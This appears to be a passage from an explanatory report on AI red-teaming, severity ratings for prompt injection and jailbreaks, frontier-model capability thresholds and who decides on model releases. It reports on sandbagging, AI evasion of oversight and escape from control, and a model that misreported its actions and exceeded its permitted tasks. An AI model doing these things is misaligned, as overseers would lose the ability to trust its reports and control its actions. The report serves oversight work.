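| 6 weeks | About 12 | About 35 |
| 12 weeks | About 23 | About 69 |

If projects still took as long as Siva Kumar said in 2022, the team would have 12 to 25 projects open at once and would need roughly 37 to 75 testers. The team's paper has 26 authors. If all of them were full-time testers, they could staff between eight and nine projects at once, and the average project could last about four and a half weeks. If each tester worked on two projects at a time, the average could be nine weeks, within the 2022 range.

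The growth in output is a better clue, because it doesn't depend on how many people work on each project. The team's yearly total grew by about half between 2024 and 2025. With the same number of testers working in the same way, the average project would have had to shrink by a third, for example from six weeks to four. The team may instead have hired people, taken on easier projects, or saved time by automating more of the work.

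Readers could calculate the average project length if the team published how many operations it has open on a typical day. If it had ten open, the average would be a tenth of a year, or a little over five weeks. Headcount wouldn't be enough, because testers can split their time between projects.

Even the average could mislead. If a team spends two weeks on each of 90 products and 42 weeks on each of ten frontier models, its projects last six weeks on average, though none of them takes close to six weeks. Companies would be more informative if they published separate figures for products and models, and said whether those figures include the time developers spend making repairs.

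### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is a fixed time limit, which lets the product's developers plan their launch and the red team assign its testers to another project in advance. But the limit doesn't depend on what the testers find. They may discover an entirely new way to get at customers' files on the last afternoon and have time to report only a single example of it.

Time limits also affect which risks testers examine. In one case in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful replies there. Other areas, where an attack takes longer to set up, may have gone untested. Experts with more open-ended assignments chose different risks and explored them in more detail, but they also knew more, so the extra time can't explain the whole difference.

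Alternatively, a team can continue until it rarely finds new kinds of failure. It can roughly estimate the chance of finding another with Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method that ecologists use to judge how many species they haven't yet seen. If testers have recorded 200 failures of 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have turned up only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. If only two kinds had turned up once, the chance would be about 1%, and the team might reasonably stop.

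That estimate assumes that the next failures will come from the same sort of testing as the last ones. If four English-speaking security engineers have found nothing new for a week, they have probably found all they can, but a Welsh speaker or a nurse might find something in ten minutes. Before concluding that no failures remain, the team should ask someone with different knowledge to test the product and see whether the number of new findings jumps.

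The estimate also ignores severity. If testers found two hundred rude replies and one transferred bank balance, the figure would still be reassuring, because only one kind of failure had appeared exactly once. Open-ended projects are also hard to manage. There is always some small chance of finding something else, but every extra week delays a launch or takes testers away from another product.

A minimum length with a condition for extending it seems better than either rule alone. For example, the company could schedule six weeks for an agent and keep two more available. If the testers found a serious new kind of failure in the fifth or sixth week, they would use the extra time to look for related ones. The company should agree on this before the project starts, because a manager three days from a launch will find it easy to believe that the team has tested enough.

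The minimum should begin when the testers get a working product. Otherwise developers who deliver it two weeks late will shorten the test by two weeks, possibly without meaning to.

### One review or continuous testing

A company can do all its red teaming in one review just before launch, or spread it over the life of the product. A late review tests something close to what customers will use, but it leaves the least time for fixes. A finding may require changes to a model whose training finished months ago.

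OpenAI spread its red teaming of GPT-4o over several phases. Testers in the first phase used early versions that were still in development. Later phases had more testers and better mitigations, and OpenAI used the results to make further improvements. Ahmad and colleagues point out that when testing starts early, some findings will be out of date by the time anyone can act on them. An early version may also be less capable than the final one, so its harmless answers are weak evidence that the final version will be safe.

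Testing after launch solves that problem, because testers can use the same product customers use, including the systems that detect abuse. But a customer may find a failure first. OpenAI still had outsiders testing the GPT-4o API when it published the model's system card in August 2024, about three months after launch.

Continuous testing matters most for products that keep changing. Suppose a company spends six weeks red-teaming its email assistant, starting in January, then lets the assistant open shared folders in March and replaces its model in May. By June, the report from that project describes a version that is no longer in use. A fixed set of automated attacks, run after each update, would catch old failures that had returned. It would probably miss a new failure that depended on the shared folders, because the attacks were written before the assistant could open them.

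Continuous testing by people takes a lot of staff time. If a company had one tester spend half a day a week on each of 100 products, it would use 2,600 working days a year. Three testers working for two weeks on each product would take 3,000 days. The weekly sessions would save little time, and testers would spend much of each one remembering where they left off. It makes more sense to automate the routine checks and call the testers back when a product gains a new power, such as permission to send money.

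## What escalates a review

A company escalates a case to deeper testing or more senior people when the case meets a stated criterion. Companies use severity ratings for flaws that testers or customers find in a product, such as an assistant that forwards private files to strangers. They also use capability thresholds for models, because a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands even when it has no known flaw. For example, a model that gives unusually good advice on growing viruses may be working exactly as its developers intended.

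### Grading a flaw in a product

Microsoft rates security flaws in its AI systems as critical, important, moderate or low. It announced these ratings in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. Its Security Response Center uses them to sort the reports it receives, and also considers how easily someone could exploit each flaw.

A prompt injection attack is rated critical if it can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without any action by the victim. It is rated important if the victim has to click at least once. The EchoLeak email would be critical under this rule because it could make Copilot leak data without a click.

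Other attacks use a model's replies to work out private information. Their ratings depend mostly on how sensitive that information is.

| What the attacker can do | Confidential information | General information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstruct training records, or infer private details in them | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
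| Extract another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be reasonably sure of the answer. Microsoft doesn't count it as a vulnerability if someone extracts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing flaws rated important or critical, but its AI classification sets no deadlines and has no rule that a critical flaw blocks a launch. The classification is mainly a guide for people who report flaws, and the AI Red Team may follow stricter rules before release.

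Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. The categories of harmful content include hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment, election falsehoods, and weapons information that isn't readily available. Staff consider how detailed the reply was, whether the information was already public, and how the user interacted with the model. Sexual material involving children goes through separate reporting channels.

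Under Microsoft's published scheme, a chatbot that encourages a bereaved user to harm himself and one that swears at him could both be "in scope". Microsoft's staff would surely treat the first as more urgent, but the scheme contains no instruction to do so. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and expects its standards to develop.

Microsoft also argues that a jailbreak shouldn't have a severity of its own, because the damage depends on the product. The harm is limited if a user tricks a chatbot into writing something offensive that only he can see, but the incident is more serious if the same trick makes an agent send messages to his colleagues.

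Companies may nevertheless agree on a common scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed one in June 2026, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for ordinary software flaws, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. To fit Microsoft's view, the scale would have to account for what the model can do in a particular product. The product matters less when a jailbreak extracts instructions for a weapon, because those would be dangerous almost anywhere.

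### Microsoft's screen for dangerous capabilities

A severity scale can't identify a model that is dangerous because it works well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for such models, including Amazon, Nvidia and the companies below.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, tracks five capabilities:

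- helping someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- helping someone to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- doing expert work autonomously, including AI research;
- escaping human control;
- manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Testing every model thoroughly for all five would take a lot of expert time, so Microsoft starts with benchmarks of more general abilities, which it calls leading indicators. They cover general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous work with tools, and advanced software engineering. A model that writes poor software is unlikely to be good at developing new cyberattacks, so a weak score can rule out some dangers with little testing. Microsoft intends to rely more on direct tests of the dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

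It runs the benchmarks during pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of data, and again when pre-training ends. It repeats them after post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and adds skills, and before deployment. After deployment, it tests the model at least every six months, because new tools or further training can make it more capable.

This screening covers any model subject to the frontier-model rules in the EU's AI Act or in the California and New York laws. It also covers any model that Microsoft has fine-tuned (trained further) using more than one-third as much computation as the base model required. If another company made the base model and hasn't revealed how much computation it required, Microsoft sets the threshold at one-third of 10^25 calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

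The previous version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), instead covered any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model whose pre-training took more than 10^26 calculations. It defined "frontier capabilities" as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six general abilities, or better results than theirs in most of the six. The 2026 version still requires deeper testing of models with frontier capabilities, but it no longer defines the term.

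The 2026 version also dropped a promise to repeat the deeper tests every six months. Microsoft now repeats them when a deployed model's risks change materially, for example because customers become able to fine-tune it. In other respects the framework became stricter. It now covers manipulation and loss of control, and it includes a round of screening after post-training. Microsoft attributes most of the revisions to new regulation and industry standards in its change log.

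### One model's path through the framework

If Microsoft took another company's model, which had been trained with 6 × 10^25 calculations, and used 2.4 × 10^25 more to teach it to maintain software, it would have to screen the result because the extra training is 40% of the original. At 30%, the fine-tuning rule wouldn't apply, even if the shorter training improved the model just as much.

Suppose the new model then scores 66% on a software engineering benchmark where the previous best was 58%. Microsoft's staff have to decide whether this counts as a frontier capability. If the benchmark has 200 questions and the two results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 9.5 percentage points, so the improvement might be chance. With 2,000 questions the margin would be about 3 points, and the improvement would almost certainly be real. The staff would still have to decide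 whether eight points is enough to matter.

They choose to investigate further. Microsoft's deeper assessment includes adversarial testing and a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Outside specialists may take part. In our example, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in popular server software and writes a working attack, but only after a tester gives it a hint.

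The framework rates cyber capability as medium if the model helps an unskilled person with parts of a simple attack, such as choosing targets for phishing. The rating is high if the model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone of low to medium skill trying to carry out a highly disruptive or destructive attack. If the model needed a hint to complete such an attack, reviewers might disagree about whether an amateur could have supplied it, for example by finding it on a hacking forum. A model that carried out minor attacks by itself would also be hard to rate, because it would exceed the description of medium without clearly reaching high.

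Autonomy is a little easier to rate. A model that completes software tasks that would take a person a few hours is rated medium, and one that handles several days' worth of general work, correcting its own errors, is rated high. A model that can manage ten hours falls between the two. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and manipulation but hasn't yet set levels for them, and says it is still studying how to evaluate them.

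The reviewers can also consider what attackers could do without the model, for example with models that anyone can download. The same test result might receive a lower rating next year if those models have become as capable by then.

| Decision | Number in the framework | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fine-tuning substantial? | Over one-third of base-model compute | Nothing, if they know the compute |
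| Is a benchmark hard enough? | Best models typically score below 70% | Whether the ability it measures is "advanced" |
| Does the model need deeper tests? | None | Whether its results are at the frontier |
| How dangerous is its help with cyberattacks? | None | Whether the uplift is "meaningful" |
| How autonomous is it? | Tasks under one hour are low | Where "a few hours" becomes "multiple days" |
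| Have the mitigations worked? | None | Whether the risk is now medium or lower |

If the reviewers rate the model high risk for cyberattacks, Microsoft must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) against insiders and most criminal groups, which includes restricting access and having a red team try to steal them. The developers must also add safety mitigations, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it first to trusted users. Testers then reassess the model, and it must score medium or lower before senior executives consider its release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

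### Thresholds at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google did nothing to prevent it. Google has set these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. One covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. Another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control.

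Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached any of these levels. At a critical level, it also needs a safety case, an argument that the mitigations have reduced the risk enough. For misuse, the risk judgement isn't required before Google uses the model internally or develops it further. For AI research and misalignment, the judgement also covers risky internal uses.

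Google may take into account that another public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

Meta announced its current policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The policy covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. It first identifies catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties, and then the abilities a model would need to contribute to one. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It is critical if continued development alone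 could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

Unlike Microsoft, Meta gives a numerical trigger for deeper cyber tests. Testers give the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't go ahead with that deployment until it has tested the model on harder ones. The high rating stands only if the model can do something like break into a realistic company network without setting off the usual alarms.

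The trigger is more sensitive than it looks. If every challenge were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that succeeded 13% of the time on a single attempt would solve 75% of challenges within ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10). Many models will probably reach the harder tests without being dangerous. That seems right for a first screen, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

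Meta also gives illustrative figures for one kind of mitigation. It would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass even if up to 60% of the attacks produced unsafe replies. Meta says it may raise the requirement for more capable models or riskier deployments. The 40% figure looks low, but publishing it gives outsiders a specific requirement to criticise.

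OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a kind of threat with no real precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.

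OpenAI studies nuclear weapons and long autonomous operations as research categories, but doesn't set High and Critical thresholds for them. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws. That document has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach.

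| Company | Capabilities with thresholds | Levels | What the higher levels require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Low, medium, high, critical | At high or critical, reduce the risk to medium or lower before release |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, stealth | Tracked, critical | Accept the remaining risk before external release; at critical, write a safety case |
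| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Moderate or lower, high, critical | At high, mitigate before deployment; at critical, also continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High, Critical | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, halt development until safeguards are specified |

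"Critical" means different things at different companies. At OpenAI, a critical rating can stop development. At Google, critical is the main threshold, and for misuse it mostly restricts external release. Microsoft requires stronger security for a model rated critical than for one rated high, but otherwise publishes the same requirement for both. To interpret a claim that a model "isn't critical", readers need to know which company's framework it refers to.

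### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, to a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and the judgement of experts. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

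A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many".

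Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI acted before it was sure, as a precautionary threshold is meant to ensure. It tightened security around its most capable models, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet the new controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

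These steps were substantial but not a complete halt, because work on Astra could continue if it met the new controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls were the "specified" Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably argue that they were, but it didn't say so in its 7 August announcement.

eWeek reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework that August. The 2025 version needed updating because it named a Critical standard without specifying what would meet it. But a company that writes the standard when a valuable model is already close to the threshold will be tempted to write one the model can pass.

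### Who interprets the thresholds

Microsoft says it defines its thresholds in words because the science is young and models vary. A fixed score can mislead. A model might reach it because the answers were in its training data, or fall a point short and still be dangerous. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

But the company that decides whether uplift is "meaningful" also earns money from the release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's latest revision, describes it as an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

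Numbers are probably best used to force a closer review, as Meta does with its hacking challenges. Experts can then weigh evidence that no single score captures, but they can't skip the review just because they think the model doesn't look worrying. The company should also publish the reasons for its final rating, so that critics can identify the step they dispute.

### When benchmarks fill up

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If two later models score 97% and 98%, testers can't tell from the scores whether one is much more dangerous than the other.

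Microsoft chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This works only if staff replace the benchmarks quickly. A benchmark on which scores rose as fast as they did on OpenAI's hacking challenges would have qualified in August and been too easy by November. OpenAI responded by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. This greatly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model but adds work on models that turn out to be harmless.

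Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that it has time to respond before a later model reaches that level. Such a margin has to be at least as large as the progress a company expects between assessments. OpenAI's scores on one test rose by 49 points in three months, which was unusually fast. At that rate, a company that tested every three months would need a margin of about 49 points, and one that tested every six months would need nearly the whole scale.

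Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for its safety margin. It may also adjust the threshold after a model crosses it, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company could put off a serious response indefinitely by raising the threshold each time a model crossed it. Outsiders would therefore need to know about each change and the reason for it. Google's partial answer is that it already applies some mitigations before models reach critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025).

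### When a model performs below its ability

A low score can also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. The model may have refused the task, lacked a tool or run out of time. An attacker who spends a month on the problem may get much further.

The companies try to correct for this by eliciting the model's full ability. Microsoft says the effort should reflect the resources of the attackers it is worried about. Meta may train a version that doesn't refuse requests, and it lets agents keep working until extra effort stops improving their results or they reach their limit. Its staff also read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. If an agent failed a hacking challenge because someone had forgotten to install a program, its low score wouldn't reflect its skill. Meta also keeps some tests from the teams that train the model, so they can't tune it to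 those tests.

Google makes an exception for AI research. It expects that outsiders might try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but it doesn't expect them to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. It can therefore also judge a model's ability to do AI research by checking how much its models have sped up its own work.

Elicitation takes specialised staff and time, and a company with a launch date may skip the most demanding parts, as OpenAI reportedly did with the fine-tuning tests on its newer models in 2025.

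A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds signs of this, its framework calls for a test that overcomes the problem or a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored. For example, if a model solved 50 of 100 tasks and appeared to fail another 20 deliberately, the testers could treat its score as 70. But this correction works only if they notice the deliberate failures, which a more capable model may hide better.

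Meta treats a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently as a possible route to loss of control, so evidence of this ability can count directly against the model. A company can also look for tasks that a model failed in testing but completes for customers. Google uses what it learns after release to update its risk assessments and mitigations, but by then people can already use the model.

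## Who decides on release

An executive or a small group below the board decides whether to release a product. Most people who see the red team's report on its way up the company can only advise. The board mostly checks how the process is working and does not usually decide on individual launches. Companies tend to call all of these roles "governance", so it's easy to mistake an adviser for someone who can stop a launch.

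### Microsoft, from the tester to the board

Suppose Microsoft's AI Red Team tests an assistant that ranks patients for a clinic to call. The testers find that a planted email can move one patient to the top of the list, and they report this to the developers, who have to fix it. Because the assistant affects access to healthcare, it also needs a Sensitive Use review, which involves the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft describes that office's role as oversight and guidance. Its reviewers can add requirements, but Microsoft doesn't explain who decides if the developers dispute one.

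Many release decisions are about how much usefulness to give up for safety. Before Microsoft launched its image generator MAI-Image-1 in 2025, testers found that it sometimes drew children when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The developers made the safety filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft writes that "assessment teams" reviewed the results at every release checkpoint, but it's unclear whether they or the developers decided that the extra protection was worth the false alarms. For the next version, staff checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand, rated the risk low and kept the same safeguards.

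Disputes can go higher. Product groups have responsible AI "champions", who work with leaders in their divisions. Those leaders support the corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business who make up the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads the Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI.

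*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, describes the Council as a place to "confront difficult questions", but the Council's oversight meetings are quarterly. With 450 Sensitive Use cases a year, about 112 would arrive between meetings, and a three-hour meeting would leave less than two minutes for each. The Council therefore probably settles policy and a few contested cases, and its leaders may deal with urgent ones between meetings. The clinic's assistant would almost certainly launch without the Council discussing it.

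Microsoft's board of directors is above the Council. The company's responsible AI leaders regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to report progress and to bring AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk. The committee oversees this work, but Microsoft doesn't mention it approving launches. The directors could presumably still tell the chief executive to stop a launch if they knew about it.

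Microsoft is much clearer about who decides on its most capable models. After the deeper capability assessment, staff send the results to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, with a recommendation. According to Microsoft's framework, the recommendation has to argue that:

- the mitigations have brought the risk down to low or medium;
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh the risk that remains;
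- the mitigations and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy release.

The Executive Officers make the final decision on release. They must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This gives them a reason to send back a weak assessment, but the people who approve the release are also the ones who check the evidence for it. Microsoft adds independent internal audit and board oversight, although neither necessarily happens before a particular launch.

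The framework doesn't name the Executive Officers. Smith and Scott are the obvious candidates, but the officers may delegate the decision, and Microsoft has published no limit on how far down it can go. A decision by the company's president is very different from one by a vice president whose division built the model.

### Whether Microsoft's red team can block a launch

Microsoft's main public documents on releases do not give its AI Red Team the power to block a launch itself, though people often claim that it can. In its *Voluntary Commitments* of July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that qualified experts independent of the product team would red team high-risk systems before deployment, and that it would share summaries of the tests with "key stakeholders". Three months later, it told the UK government that it was setting up processes for the AI Red Team to do this for every high-risk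 generative AI product.

These promises require a product to be tested, but not to pass. Microsoft would break its promise if it launched a high-risk product before the red team had tested it, but not if it launched the product after a terrible report. For frontier models, the framework gives the release decision to executives.

The red team can still delay a launch in practice. If the testers need another week, the company has to wait or break its commitment, and an executive who has read about a stolen patient record may decide to wait longer. Microsoft may also have internal rules that give the team more power. But outsiders can't check a veto that depends on unpublished rules, and they might not notice if executives removed it.

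### The joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft also reviewed some models jointly with OpenAI before release. The two companies set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required such a review. A model that reached the capability thresholds they had agreed on went to the board before its first release, or before either company later put it into a product. The board's job included finding out what the model could do.

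The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Staff prepared detailed papers for each review, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for AI products) and OpenAI's experience of releasing models. The papers recorded how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including any adversarial testing and outside evaluations, so a red team's findings could reach the board as one part of them.

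Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product that contained the model. The second review was necessary because a product adds both risks and safeguards. For example, when Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing Chat, it limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift, and a review of the model alone couldn't have tested that limit.

In its 2023 account, Microsoft said that thresholds triggered a "review", but not whether a model needed the board's approval or what happened if the companies disagreed. It also did not name the board's members. If each company had half the seats, either could presumably have blocked approval, but such a board can also deadlock as a launch date approaches.

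The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft's 2026 framework describes the company's release decisions without mentioning the board. Microsoft may have replaced it with internal procedures as the company began to develop more frontier models itself, or the board may still review OpenAI's models under an agreement that neither company has publicised. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft can't tell from the framework whether the two companies reviewed the model jointly.

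### The test in India

The strongest evidence on whether the joint board constrained anyone in practice comes from an event in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described it to Kevin Roose for a New York Times article published on 4 June 2024. In the NZ Herald's reprint, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and the complaint was that the joint board hadn't approved the test. Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

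Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the tests hadn't used GPT-4, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. At that stage it was reasonable to doubt the story. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article, and that it rested on what "some employees believed".

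In 2023, Microsoft had also given an innocent explanation of its work in India. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may be true, but the programme could still have moved to GPT-4 by 2022.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, includes the claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after the New Yorker published an investigation. Both accounts are second-hand, but Microsoft would have little reason to confirm a story it had denied unless the story was true.

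Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's investigation goes further than the 2024 article, reporting that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the incident was more than a failure to submit a form. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in the investigation, said it had been "kind of completely ignored".

By Microsoft's description, the joint board was supposed to review a model before its first release or its use in a product. In India, members of the public were using an unreleased model in a search engine. Microsoft could argue that a limited test isn't a release, and companies do need real users to find some problems, with a small test limiting the damage. But if a company can avoid review by calling the first stage a test, the review will begin only after people have been exposed to the risk.

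The episode also changes how to read Microsoft's October 2023 statement to the UK government, which cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through the joint review. The review may have come before the public launch in March 2023, but most readers would probably have assumed that it came before any member of the public used the model.

The two companies had already disagreed over Bing. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4, but Microsoft launched it anyway. Microsoft was free to reject that warning because it was only advice. The India test raises the separate question of whether Microsoft could ignore the board.

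OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to object. Tasha McCauley, a director from November 2018 to November 2023 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. According to Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

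In both cases the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the joint board had decided. As a simple precaution, the joint board could have sent its decisions straight to the directors of both companies. The board would also have needed some control over the software, because Microsoft ran Bing and OpenAI's members could object to the test but probably couldn't switch it off.

### Councils and officers at the other companies

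Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate" governance bodies were to review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. The framework listed three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg; DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council; and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Because these were examples, no single council had to review every case.

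Approving a response plan is separate from approving a launch. According to Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews test results and informs release decisions, so its role at that stage is advisory. The report doesn't identify who makes the final decision.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to a leadership team whose members it didn't name. That team could ask for more tests, require further mitigations or approve the release. It is unclear whether the same people decide under Meta's current policy, adopted in April 2026. If the leaders of Meta Superintelligence Labs now decide, the division that builds the models also approves their release.

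OpenAI separates the roles more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. This power is the closest that any of these companies comes to an independent veto, but directors can use it only if they are well enough informed, and the India test shows that they may not be.

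Anthropic assigns the decision to a named post. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the officer in October 2024. A named officer is easier to hold responsible than a council because the officer can't claim to have been outvoted. But a co-founder usually owns a large stake in the company, so Kaplan has an interest in its commercial success too.

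The table sets these arrangements side by side.

| Company or body | Who takes part | Power to block a release | Appeal for an overruled tester | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice presidents, led by Smith and Scott | Not established | Not established | Membership by role, how often it meets |
| Microsoft, frontier models | Executive Officers or delegates | Yes | None stated; staff can report concerns anonymously | Risk classification and evaluations |
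| Joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI; members not established | Not established; Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in 2022 | Not established | A short description in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and compliance councils | Approval of response plans; advice on releases | Not established | Model reports |
| Meta, 2025 policy | An unnamed leadership team | Yes | Not established | Safety reports |
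| OpenAI | Advisory group, chief executive, board committee | Chief executive and board | Not established | System cards |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | None stated; staff can report breaches anonymously | Reports on models and safeguards |

The appeal column is the weakest. Microsoft protects employees who raise concerns from retaliation, and it recently updated its whistleblower process to cover AI. These measures help someone who thinks a colleague has broken the rules, but they don't help much when a tester believes the executive made a bad decision within the rules, because a complaint doesn't pause the launch while someone investigates.

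### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Executives sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

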